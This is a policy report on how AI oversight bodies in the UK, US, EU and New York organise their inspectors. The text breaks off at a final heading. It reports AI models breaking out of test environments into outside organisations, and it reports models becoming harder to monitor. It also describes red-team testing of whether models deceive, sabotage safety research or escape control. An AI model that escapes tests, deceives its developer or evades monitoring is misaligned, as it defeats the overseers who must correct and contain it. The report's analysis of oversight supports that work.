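Rotation does not seem to help everywhere. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found better audits in the three years after a rotation. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger.

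The US results are even less favourable to rotation. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator on about 3,300 companies and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's tenure, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. Audits took more hours after a handover. Audit firms often had the next partner shadow the current one beforehand. The transition was more disruptive when several team members left together.

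These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Chinese ones. US auditors already face inspections by their own regulator and lawsuits from investors, which may keep a long-serving partner careful. The average could also include some partners who improved with time and others who became less careful. Still, the US findings are a reason not to assume that familiarity always does damage.

### The Gujarat trial

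Only one of these studies was a randomized experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year trial in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to plants in the treatment group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

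Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The new system greatly reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers knew the true emissions as well as the reported ones, so they could tell lenient auditors from compliant plants, which they couldn't have done by only counting violations.

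The treatment combined several changes, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the pay or the repeat measurements. The auditors also started with a much worse conflict of interest than any government inspector has, because their income depended on the client's goodwill. The trial is therefore strong evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, but weaker evidence about company teams of public employees. A regulator with either kind of team could copy the repeat measurements, for example by having a second examiner redo a few tests each year without seeing the first examiner's results.

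### From routine visits to company teams

None of these studies compares an agency that groups its staff by company with one that groups them by risk. A returning inspector resembles a member of a company team, but the FDA's investigators visited a device plant about once every two years, while a resident inspector works on site every day. The effect measured at device plants may therefore not be the same size for company teams.

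Most of the studies also concern common events, such as a dirty kitchen or a late correction to the accounts. Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that private auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected safety standard. A few weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. The average doesn't show whether an inspector who reports 15% fewer routine faults would still notice a locked fire exit or stopped noticing it years ago.

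### How long a posting should last

An invented example shows how a regulator might think about tenure. An inspector joins a site that always has 100 faults. Each year she learns to recognize half of the faults she couldn't recognize before. After the first year, familiarity also costs her 10% of her remaining vigilance each year. With L for the rate of learning and F for the yearly loss of vigilance, the share of faults she finds in year t is:

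share found = [1 − (1 − L)ᵗ] × (1 − F)ᵗ⁻¹

She finds 50 faults in her first year, then 68, 71, 68 and 64. Her best year is the third, but the regulator should keep her for four, because her replacement will start again at 50. The regulator needs the highest average over a whole posting, and that is 62.8 for three years, 64.2 for four and 64.1 for five. Changing either rate changes the answer:

| Learning per year (L) | Vigilance lost per year (F) | Best length of posting | Average share of faults found |
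|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 7 years | 73% |
| 50% | 10% | 4 years | 64% |
| 50% | 20% | 3 years | 55% |
| 25% | 10% | 7 years | 44% |

A site that takes longer to learn justifies a longer posting, even if the inspector loses vigilance just as fast. The regulator could not determine the rate of learning or the rate of lost vigilance from its own records. This inspector's findings fall from 71 in the third year to 64 in the fifth, but they would fall just as much if the inspector had stayed equally vigilant and the plant had fixed a tenth of its faults. The regulator would have to send a different inspector to find out which had happened.

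The example also assumes that every new inspector starts with no knowledge. If a good handover gave each one the equivalent of a year's knowledge, at the original rates the best posting length would fall to two years and the average would rise to 77%. One way to provide such a handover is shadowing, which US audit firms use before a change of partner.

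## How the UK and US AI institutes group their staff

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and both organized most of their testing by type of risk. Neither was a regulator. They tested models that developers chose to share and could not demand a company's records, enter its offices or stop a release. This lack of power helps explain why they relied on risk-domain teams. It has also left them dependent on developers and, in 2026, exposed to pressure from the White House.

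### The UK institute's teams

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the government. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in 2025. According to the institute's *Apply to join AISI*, its founders thought the government needed its own AI experts.

The UK's AI Security Institute started with £100 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that by August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, and had hired much faster than the EU's AI Office. The institute's June 2026 job notice, *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200, with more than 100 technical staff. Either the institute had lost some non-technical staff or it had changed how it counted them. The institute says it has £66 million a year to spend.

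In 2024 a Testing Team developed and ran evaluations, according to a job notice from what was then the AI Safety Institute. By 2026 more specialized teams did this work, including these:

| Team | What it studies |
|---|---|
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Whether models can carry out cyberattacks, work for long periods without help, or do AI research |
| Chem-Bio | Whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons |
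| Red Team: Misuse | Whether users can get past a model's safeguards |
| Red Team: Alignment | Whether models deceive people, sabotage research or try to escape control |
| Red Team: Control | Whether a developer's restrictions and monitoring would contain a model that misbehaved |
| Human Influence | Whether models manipulate people or sway their views |

The AI Security Institute's Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, has three sub-teams that share tools and findings, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. Other researchers support all the subjects. Some improve the measurements, and others try to get the best possible performance out of each model, so that a low score does not just reflect a poor test.

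Two equal leaders run the institute. The Chief Research Officer is in charge of the science. The Director is in charge of policy, national security and operations, and has to secure developers' cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust". The specialists also deal directly with developers. For example, the Misuse sub-team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Control sub-team tests safeguards in partnership with companies.

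These job notices include no role for gathering everything the institute knows about a single developer. The Director or the Chief Research Officer would have to notice any pattern across several teams' findings.

### From a developer's model to the institute's report

The AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. The methods in the institute's *Our Research Agenda* suggest roughly how such a test proceeds.

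Much of the work comes before the developer grants access. The cyber specialists and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, identify attacks that could do serious damage. They work out which skills a model would need for each attack and build tasks that measure those skills. When the institute wrote its research agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber tasks, the hardest of which required expert skill.

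Once the developer gives them access, the specialists run the automated tasks first because they are quick. The results often understate what a skilled attacker could do with the model, so cyber and AI experts then work with the model directly and record how much human help it needs. The team also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to try to break into. The AI Security Institute reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

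These results measure the model's ability to attack, not how easily a criminal could get past the developer's safeguards, which the Misuse sub-team studies. The Alignment sub-team tests the model's own conduct, for example by checking whether it would sabotage AI safety research. Chemical and biological specialists need their own tests, and the institute leaves the details of that work out of its research agenda because they are sensitive.

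The teams send their findings to the developer, to British officials and to allied governments. The developer decides for itself whether to fix any weaknesses and when to release the model. The institute publishes some of its results, including the GPT-5.5 cyber evaluation. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

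### The US centre from 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024 it signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release and to research risks and safeguards with it.

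The US AI Safety Institute negotiated access one company at a time but organized expertise by risk. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

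This arrangement gave the institute access to people it could not easily have hired. An Energy Department scientist who knows how nuclear weapons work can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous, and the secrets needed to judge it can stay in that department. But the scientist still has a job and a manager there, so the taskforce had the weakness that Gulick saw in mixed structures.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He still defined its work largely by risk, telling it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also to assess foreign AI systems.

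By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press (AP) investigation published by ABC News the following month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a small organization in trouble. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute became acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its test results, and in August Congress began asking why.

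AP put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) gave a figure of $15 million and considered even that too little to test models systematically. Bills in Congress would give the centre more money and authority.

### The White House and the SI Force

During 2026 control of the centre moved towards the White House. Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed this to the news site The Information. In November two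 former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It replied that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House also said he had commissioned a report from his science advisers on the technology's risks. From AP's account of the reply, it is still unclear what the force does or how it shares work with CAISSI.

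The SI Force may be the White House AI task force that Geller (2026) described in early November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. That group was trying to work with critical infrastructure operators on AI security. It did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which normally advises those operators and had belonged to the 2024 taskforce. Experts told Geller that the group could stumble without CISA. If the SI Force is the same group, its work overlaps with the centre's cyber testing, but it lacks one of the government's main groups of cyber specialists.

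*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October. A cyber specialist at the centre might therefore receive instructions from the acting director, the Commerce Secretary or one of several White House officials. The White House has not said who would decide if those instructions conflicted.

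### Why institutes without legal powers relied on specialists

The UK institute chose its subjects because they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Its circumstances also made it sensible to organize its teams by subject.

The institute mainly produced tests. Tests have large spillovers, which favour risk-domain teams in Besanko and colleagues' model. A simulated network takes a lot of effort to build, but the cyber team can use it to test every new AI model. Teams for individual companies would have had to share their tests or build the same ones several times.

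Experts were also scarce. The institute offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and almost half of the top figure is a special allowance added to the civil service salary. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars, according to Transformer. If the institute divided 100 technical staff evenly among the six risk domains in its research agenda, each domain would have about 17 people. If it first divided them among five AI companies, each company team would have only three or four people per domain, and losing one biologist could leave a team unable to judge a model's answer about viruses.

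A company team is also less useful when access is voluntary. Its main advantage is knowing a company's records, managers and past promises, but the company doesn't have to share that information with an institute that has no legal powers. If the company stopped cooperating, the team would have little to do, whereas a cyber team could test another company's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's permission.

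The institute's partners in government also specialize. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyberattacks and with the Home Office and the police on crime, so its findings on each subject have an obvious recipient. No British ministry is responsible for Anthropic or OpenAI as a whole.

The institute could still have added one person per developer to keep a file on that company. Five people would have been a small part of a staff of 200, and each could at least have compared what the specialist teams learned about their company.

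### What tests of models leave out

A test shows what a model can do, but much of the risk depends on how the developer behaves. One example is internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, often before public release. A model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer may have been in use for weeks before an outside tester sees it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

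The UK institute studies internal deployment as a research problem. Its research agenda includes plans to test whether a model could hide flaws in a developer's code or steal a copy of a model. A newer group builds detailed scenarios of models deceiving their developers during internal use, according to a job notice from the AI Security Institute. The Control sub-team tests companies' defences against such behaviour. But a control that performs well in a joint experiment may not be running on every system where the company needs it. An examiner would have to see the company's internal systems and logs to find out.

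Similar questions arise about a developer's security practices. A developer's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. A cyber specialist can measure whether an AI system can steal weights. But whether an employee could steal them depends on who has access, how often managers review that access, and what managers did after the last breach.

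Many developers have also published safety frameworks, in which they promise certain precautions when a model reaches a given level of danger. The institute's tests can help establish that a model has reached that level, but they cannot show whether the company then took the promised precautions or which executive approved an exception. An examiner would need the minutes and emails for that, as congressional investigators did when they looked into aducanumab.

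In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply, according to ABC News.

Grouping staff by risk did not cause most of these gaps. A security team with legal powers could inspect how every developer stores its weights, and another team could compare how well companies keep their promises. Company teams without legal powers could not have demanded the records either. The grouping matters more for problems that involve several subjects, such as a developer regularly rushing its safety work to meet release dates.

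### Dependence on developers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did not give the institute its new model, Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, and that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had limited the model to a set of US organizations and said it was working with the US government to expand access.

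Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report. The institute regained access 17 days later, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, about two weeks before Politico's story.

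The episode shows that a company can leave the institute out without legal penalty, although Anthropic appears to have done so at its government's request and not to punish the institute for criticism. Staff who know they can be left out have a reason to be careful about how they present bad results, as New York Fed examiners were when they feared that Goldman would stop telling them about its deals.

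There is some evidence against such timidity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A captured tester would probably have kept some of this quiet. But both sides can easily discuss a weakness that the developer can fix before release, and doing so may make the developer look responsible. A finding that delayed a company by months would be a better test. The institute also decides what to publish, so outsiders cannot compare its public reports with what it told the companies in private.

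Developers also benefit, because the institute's experts find faults that the developers' own staff have missed. In the United States, OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want better testing, but it may also prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

Several of the UK institute's leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who led a governance team at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute could hardly have become competent so quickly without such people. Their careers also make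 cultural capture more likely, but that alone doesn't show that they have been lenient.

Officials also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in Parliament, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA does not test models for the government, so the case is little evidence about the institute's own findings. But it suggests that a cooling-off period for the institute's staff alone would miss some people with influence over AI policy.

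Risk-domain teams offer some protection, because a specialist who tests several companies' models depends less on any one of them. This protection is weaker when there are only a few leading developers. The Director's job is a greater concern, because the Director must keep companies willing to share their models while also advising ministers on their dangers. At the FAA, managers with a similar mix of duties sometimes overruled specialists in Boeing's favour. The Chief Research Officer's equal rank should help the UK institute's scientists be heard if they disagree with the Director.

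### Political pressure

Political pressure can make a government too harsh as well as too lenient, or lead it to treat similar companies differently. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told administration officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

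Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order, and that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department at the time. The government may have had reasons it did not disclose, so this does not prove a political motive. But a published evaluation of both models on the same tests would have let outsiders judge whether they deserved different treatment.

Closer ties to the White House could make such suspicions harder to dispel. Critics told AP that officials might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an official who can increase the centre's budget can also delay its reports.

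The same White House connections affect the British institute. Politico reported that the request to withhold models from it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross, who runs that office, also helps manage CAISSI. British ministers could ask Parliament for a law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. Such a law would have been of limited use with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organizations.

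Rotation and cooling-off periods do little against this kind of pressure, because it comes from the officials in charge of the testers. A fixed term would make it harder to remove the director within days for an unwelcome finding. A legal duty to publish results by a deadline, with secret details removed, would make it harder to hide the finding. Either measure would work with company or risk-domain teams.

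## AI regulators with legal powers in the EU and New York

The European Union and New York State have given officials legal powers over frontier developers that the British and American institutes lack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents, test a model without its developer's consent, and impose fines. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mostly on reports that developers must file. Legal powers weaken one argument against company teams, because a developer can no longer leave its team idle by ceasing to cooperate. But both governments' published plans group staff by type of work instead of by developer.

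### Units of the European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, two of which matter most to frontier developers. When the office opened in 2024, its Regulation and Compliance unit was to contribute to investigations and administer sanctions, according to EUbusiness. The AI Safety unit was to identify "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) reported that this unit also oversees the testing of those models.

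The office has therefore separated legal work from technical work. A single unit covers all systemic risks, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If the unit's cyber and biological specialists each found a modest fault at the same company, their head of unit could put the two findings together.

The other four units deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and AI "for societal good", so the office has to promote European AI as well as police AI companies. The OCC once had a similar conflict between its goals. The conflict is milder in Brussels because most leading developers are American, but it would be sharper in a case against Mistral, which is French.

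In mid-2026 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that on 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they all joined the safety unit, it would nearly double.

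The office has found it hard to recruit. According to Transformer, its job notices in 2025 offered lightly taxed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, and hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. At least two employees left for the UK institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts.

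Senior posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, about a year and a half after the office opened (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post was still vacant a year later. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

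Estimates of the staff the EU AI Office needs are much higher than its current headcount. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

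### Who covers each developer

The Commission's published structure includes no company teams, but some of these people could still be assigned to particular developers. An official in the safety unit could be the usual contact for OpenAI or Google and keep the file on that company, and an organization chart would not show it.

Full company teams are unlikely for now, because the EU AI Office is even shorter of specialists than the UK AI Security Institute. A team of four for each of five leading developers would take half of a 40-person unit. Naming one contact per developer would need far fewer staff. It would also help with rotation and cooling-off periods, because the Commission can't limit how long someone deals with a company unless it records who does.

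A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office's enforcement work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and the office can appoint panel members to test a model. The alerts are a useful check on staff who have grown used to a developer's explanations, because panel members don't deal with the developer every week. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and those who know frontier models best may have worked for the developers.

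### From a request to a fine

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act gives these powers to the Commission as a whole, so the division of labour in the following example is inferred from the units' published duties.

Suppose a developer releases a model and reports that it gives attackers little help, but security researchers then use it to break into company networks. The AI Office would probably begin with a "technical compliance dialogue", its preferred first tool according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. Specialists from the safety unit would ask how the developer tested the model and why its tests missed the problem.

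If the answers left doubts, the office could formally request documents, such as the developer's test reports and its description of the model. The safety unit would know what to ask for, and the compliance unit would make sure the request could support a later penalty. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives misleading information. It can also interview the company's employees during an investigation. An engineer might reveal that managers had cut the tests short, which the safety unit could not learn from the model.

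The office may then evaluate the model by testing it if the documents are insufficient or the Scientific Panel has raised an alert. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The safety unit handles the evaluation, with help from the panel's experts.

If the tests confirmed the danger, the Commission could order the developer to add safeguards or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offered to fix the problem first, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Both units would have to stay involved, because judging whether the promise would work is a technical question and enforcing it later is a legal one.

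Finally, the Commission could impose a fine, with the compliance unit preparing the case:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Below €500 million, the €15 million figure applies.

The staff who talk to the developer cannot fine it on their own, which limits the damage if they become too trusting. But a case reaches the later steps only if somebody finds the first answers unsatisfactory. As with nuclear resident inspectors, the people closest to the company have the most discretion at the start. The final decision has a different weakness, because the Commission also manages trade relations with the United States, and McNeil notes that recent European fines on American technology companies have irked President Trump.

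### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Makers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

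The Commission had in effect begun with a horizontal review. A small staff with answers from 30 companies can see which developer tests least or has the thinnest security plan, without first knowing any of them well. But the companies write the answers themselves, so a developer that writes well may look safer than it is.

Some developers did not receive the requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The Commission can reasonably avoid asking a company for information it has already provided. But if the company's earlier answers were less complete or less formal than replies to the requests, officials will have the weakest basis for comparing the companies they know best, and nobody can easily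 check whether they treated those companies more gently because they knew them.

The Commission treats companies differently by policy too. Its guidelines say it will place more trust in companies that signed its voluntary Code of Practice, while others can expect more requests and more detailed questions. As of May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. Signatories benefit much as drug companies with good reputations do at the FDA, except that a company can earn the Commission's trust by signing a document. The policy will work well only if the Commission withdraws its trust from signatories that break their promises.

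The requests that followed were about particular companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organizations during tests. By October the Commission was investigating both companies over the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to a report summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked the companies in November how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

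Answering those questions requires staff who can follow one company's conduct over several months. A cyber specialist can judge whether a new barrier around test environments would hold, but someone also has to compare OpenAI's answers in November with what it wrote in August and find out whether it has made the changes it describes.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, since many of the Act's duties concern models that companies have put on the market. If the Act does not cover such a model, the AI Office will have trouble examining some of the riskiest work developers do, however it groups its staff. According to WSGR Data Advisor, companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

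The enforcement steps made public by early December were requests for information. In a November open letter, several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed these requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves. Both demands would require more technical staff than sending the same information request to 30 companies, which takes few.

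### Cases against platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has more experience with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to manage risks such as illegal content. It has opened DSA proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Each case gives officials a reason to concentrate on a single company until the case ends.

The permanent staff are grouped differently. In 2022 Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, described a plan for teams covering societal, technical and economic issues, with another office to coordinate them. Data scientists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research group inside the Commission, help when a case depends on how a platform's software chooses what people see. The structure therefore combines permanent grouping by issue with temporary grouping by company. Breton's outline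 did not specify who would make the final decision if a specialist disagreed with the person running a case.

A temporary case team has less time to adopt a company's outlook than a team assigned to a bank for ten years, and its members know from the start that their case may go to court. But the Commission opens proceedings only after it suspects a violation. Staff who first study a company at that point cannot tell whether its managers have become more careless over the past two years, and what they learn may be lost when the case ends.

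Critics in the European Parliament and elsewhere have complained that the cases take too long. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. Christoph gives the Commission more credit, arguing that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings.

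A two-year wait is a bigger problem for AI because a frontier developer could replace its main model several times in that period, whereas X was still running the same service when the Commission fined it. A fine could still punish the company, but an order to fix the original model might be useless. The AI Office therefore has more need for staff who keep track of a developer between cases. However, Christoph notes that it has fewer staff than the DSA team had, and that the DSA team could draw on years of experience with competition law.

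### New York's office inside a financial regulator

New York put its new AI office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office reports to the department's superintendent and can write rules to carry out the Act (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

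Most of the Act's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and send DIGIT a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years and whenever a model changes owners.

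Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer may be the only one who knows about such an incident, so the rule will work only if the developer's staff recognize and report it.

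New York has divided the work among several bodies. DIGIT handles registration and reports, and can penalize companies for certain failures to file a disclosure or pay their share of costs. The attorney general can sue large developers for missing reports or for false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty would be negligible for a company with $10 billion in revenue, while the EU, whose maximum fines scale with company size, could fine the same company 300 times as much.

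Having one office receive reports and another bring lawsuits protects against a captured official. At the FAA's Southwest office, one supervisor could accept a report and close it himself. In New York, someone at DIGIT who became too friendly with a developer could not stop the attorney general from suing. The attorney general's staff would still have to learn about the problem, but their whistleblower portal for technology workers lets them hear about problems without relying on DIGIT.

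Testing is also separate from DIGIT's work. In November 2026, Governor Hochul announced a centre at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 scientists (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026). The centre will test frontier systems independently (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). If its scientists found a dangerous ability in a model, DIGIT could compare the finding with the developer's quarterly assessment, provided the two bodies share information.

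DIGIT was tiny when these plans took shape. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, joined in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) and EconoTimes reported that the attorney general's new AI unit had a leader and was hiring in November. Neither body had announced a target size, so New York has not yet had to choose between company teams and risk-domain teams.

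### Inherited examination habits

DIGIT already shares some methods with its parent department. The department charges firms for the cost of supervising them, and large AI developers will likewise pay assessments to fund the state's oversight. A compulsory charge is safer than a voluntary one because a company can't withhold it in protest. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches the one in the department's 2017 cybersecurity rule for financial firms.

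It is less clear whether DIGIT will examine developers the way the department examines banks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has headings for transparency, reporting, disclosure, violations and rulemaking, but none for examinations. A bank examiner can ask to see the records behind a bank's answers, but DIGIT may have to rely on what developers file unless its rules give it more access. A developer might challenge such rules in court.

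The backgrounds of its leaders also do not suggest that it will copy bank supervision. Gilman previously ran compliance at an AI security company. Kaitlin Asrow, who heads the department, worked on supervision policy at the Federal Reserve, where her subjects included AI, data privacy and financial technology, according to testimony published by the New York State Assembly. Neither job was on a resident team at a large bank, but both leaders know how companies prepare for regulators, which should help them design reports that are hard to game.

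If DIGIT begins examinations, it could follow the example of the department's cybersecurity division, which groups staff by risk. The department created the division in 2019 to advise examiners across banks and insurers and to help enforce its cyber rules. Under a similar arrangement, each large developer would have a contact at DIGIT who reads all of its filings and can call in specialists. DIGIT could need only a few of these contacts, because few companies will meet the revenue threshold.

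Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that state bank supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. This is a reason for caution, although an average across states is weak evidence about New York. State and federal examiners also took turns examining those banks, whereas no federal regulator with similar powers will alternate with New York in examining OpenAI or Anthropic.

Other states could provide part of that check. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Staff in other states could then compare what a developer told each state. However, the Trump administration opposes separate state AI rules. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, so DIGIT may need lawyers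 to defend its powers before it has enough specialists to use them.

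## Proposals to place government examiners inside AI companies

Several recent proposals in the United States would give each developer its own team of examiners, and some would place those examiners inside the companies. Others would leave the work to private evaluators. Supporters of these proposals agree that tests of finished models miss much of what a developer does. Neither the EU nor New York has published a plan to give each developer its own team.

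### The case for watching companies

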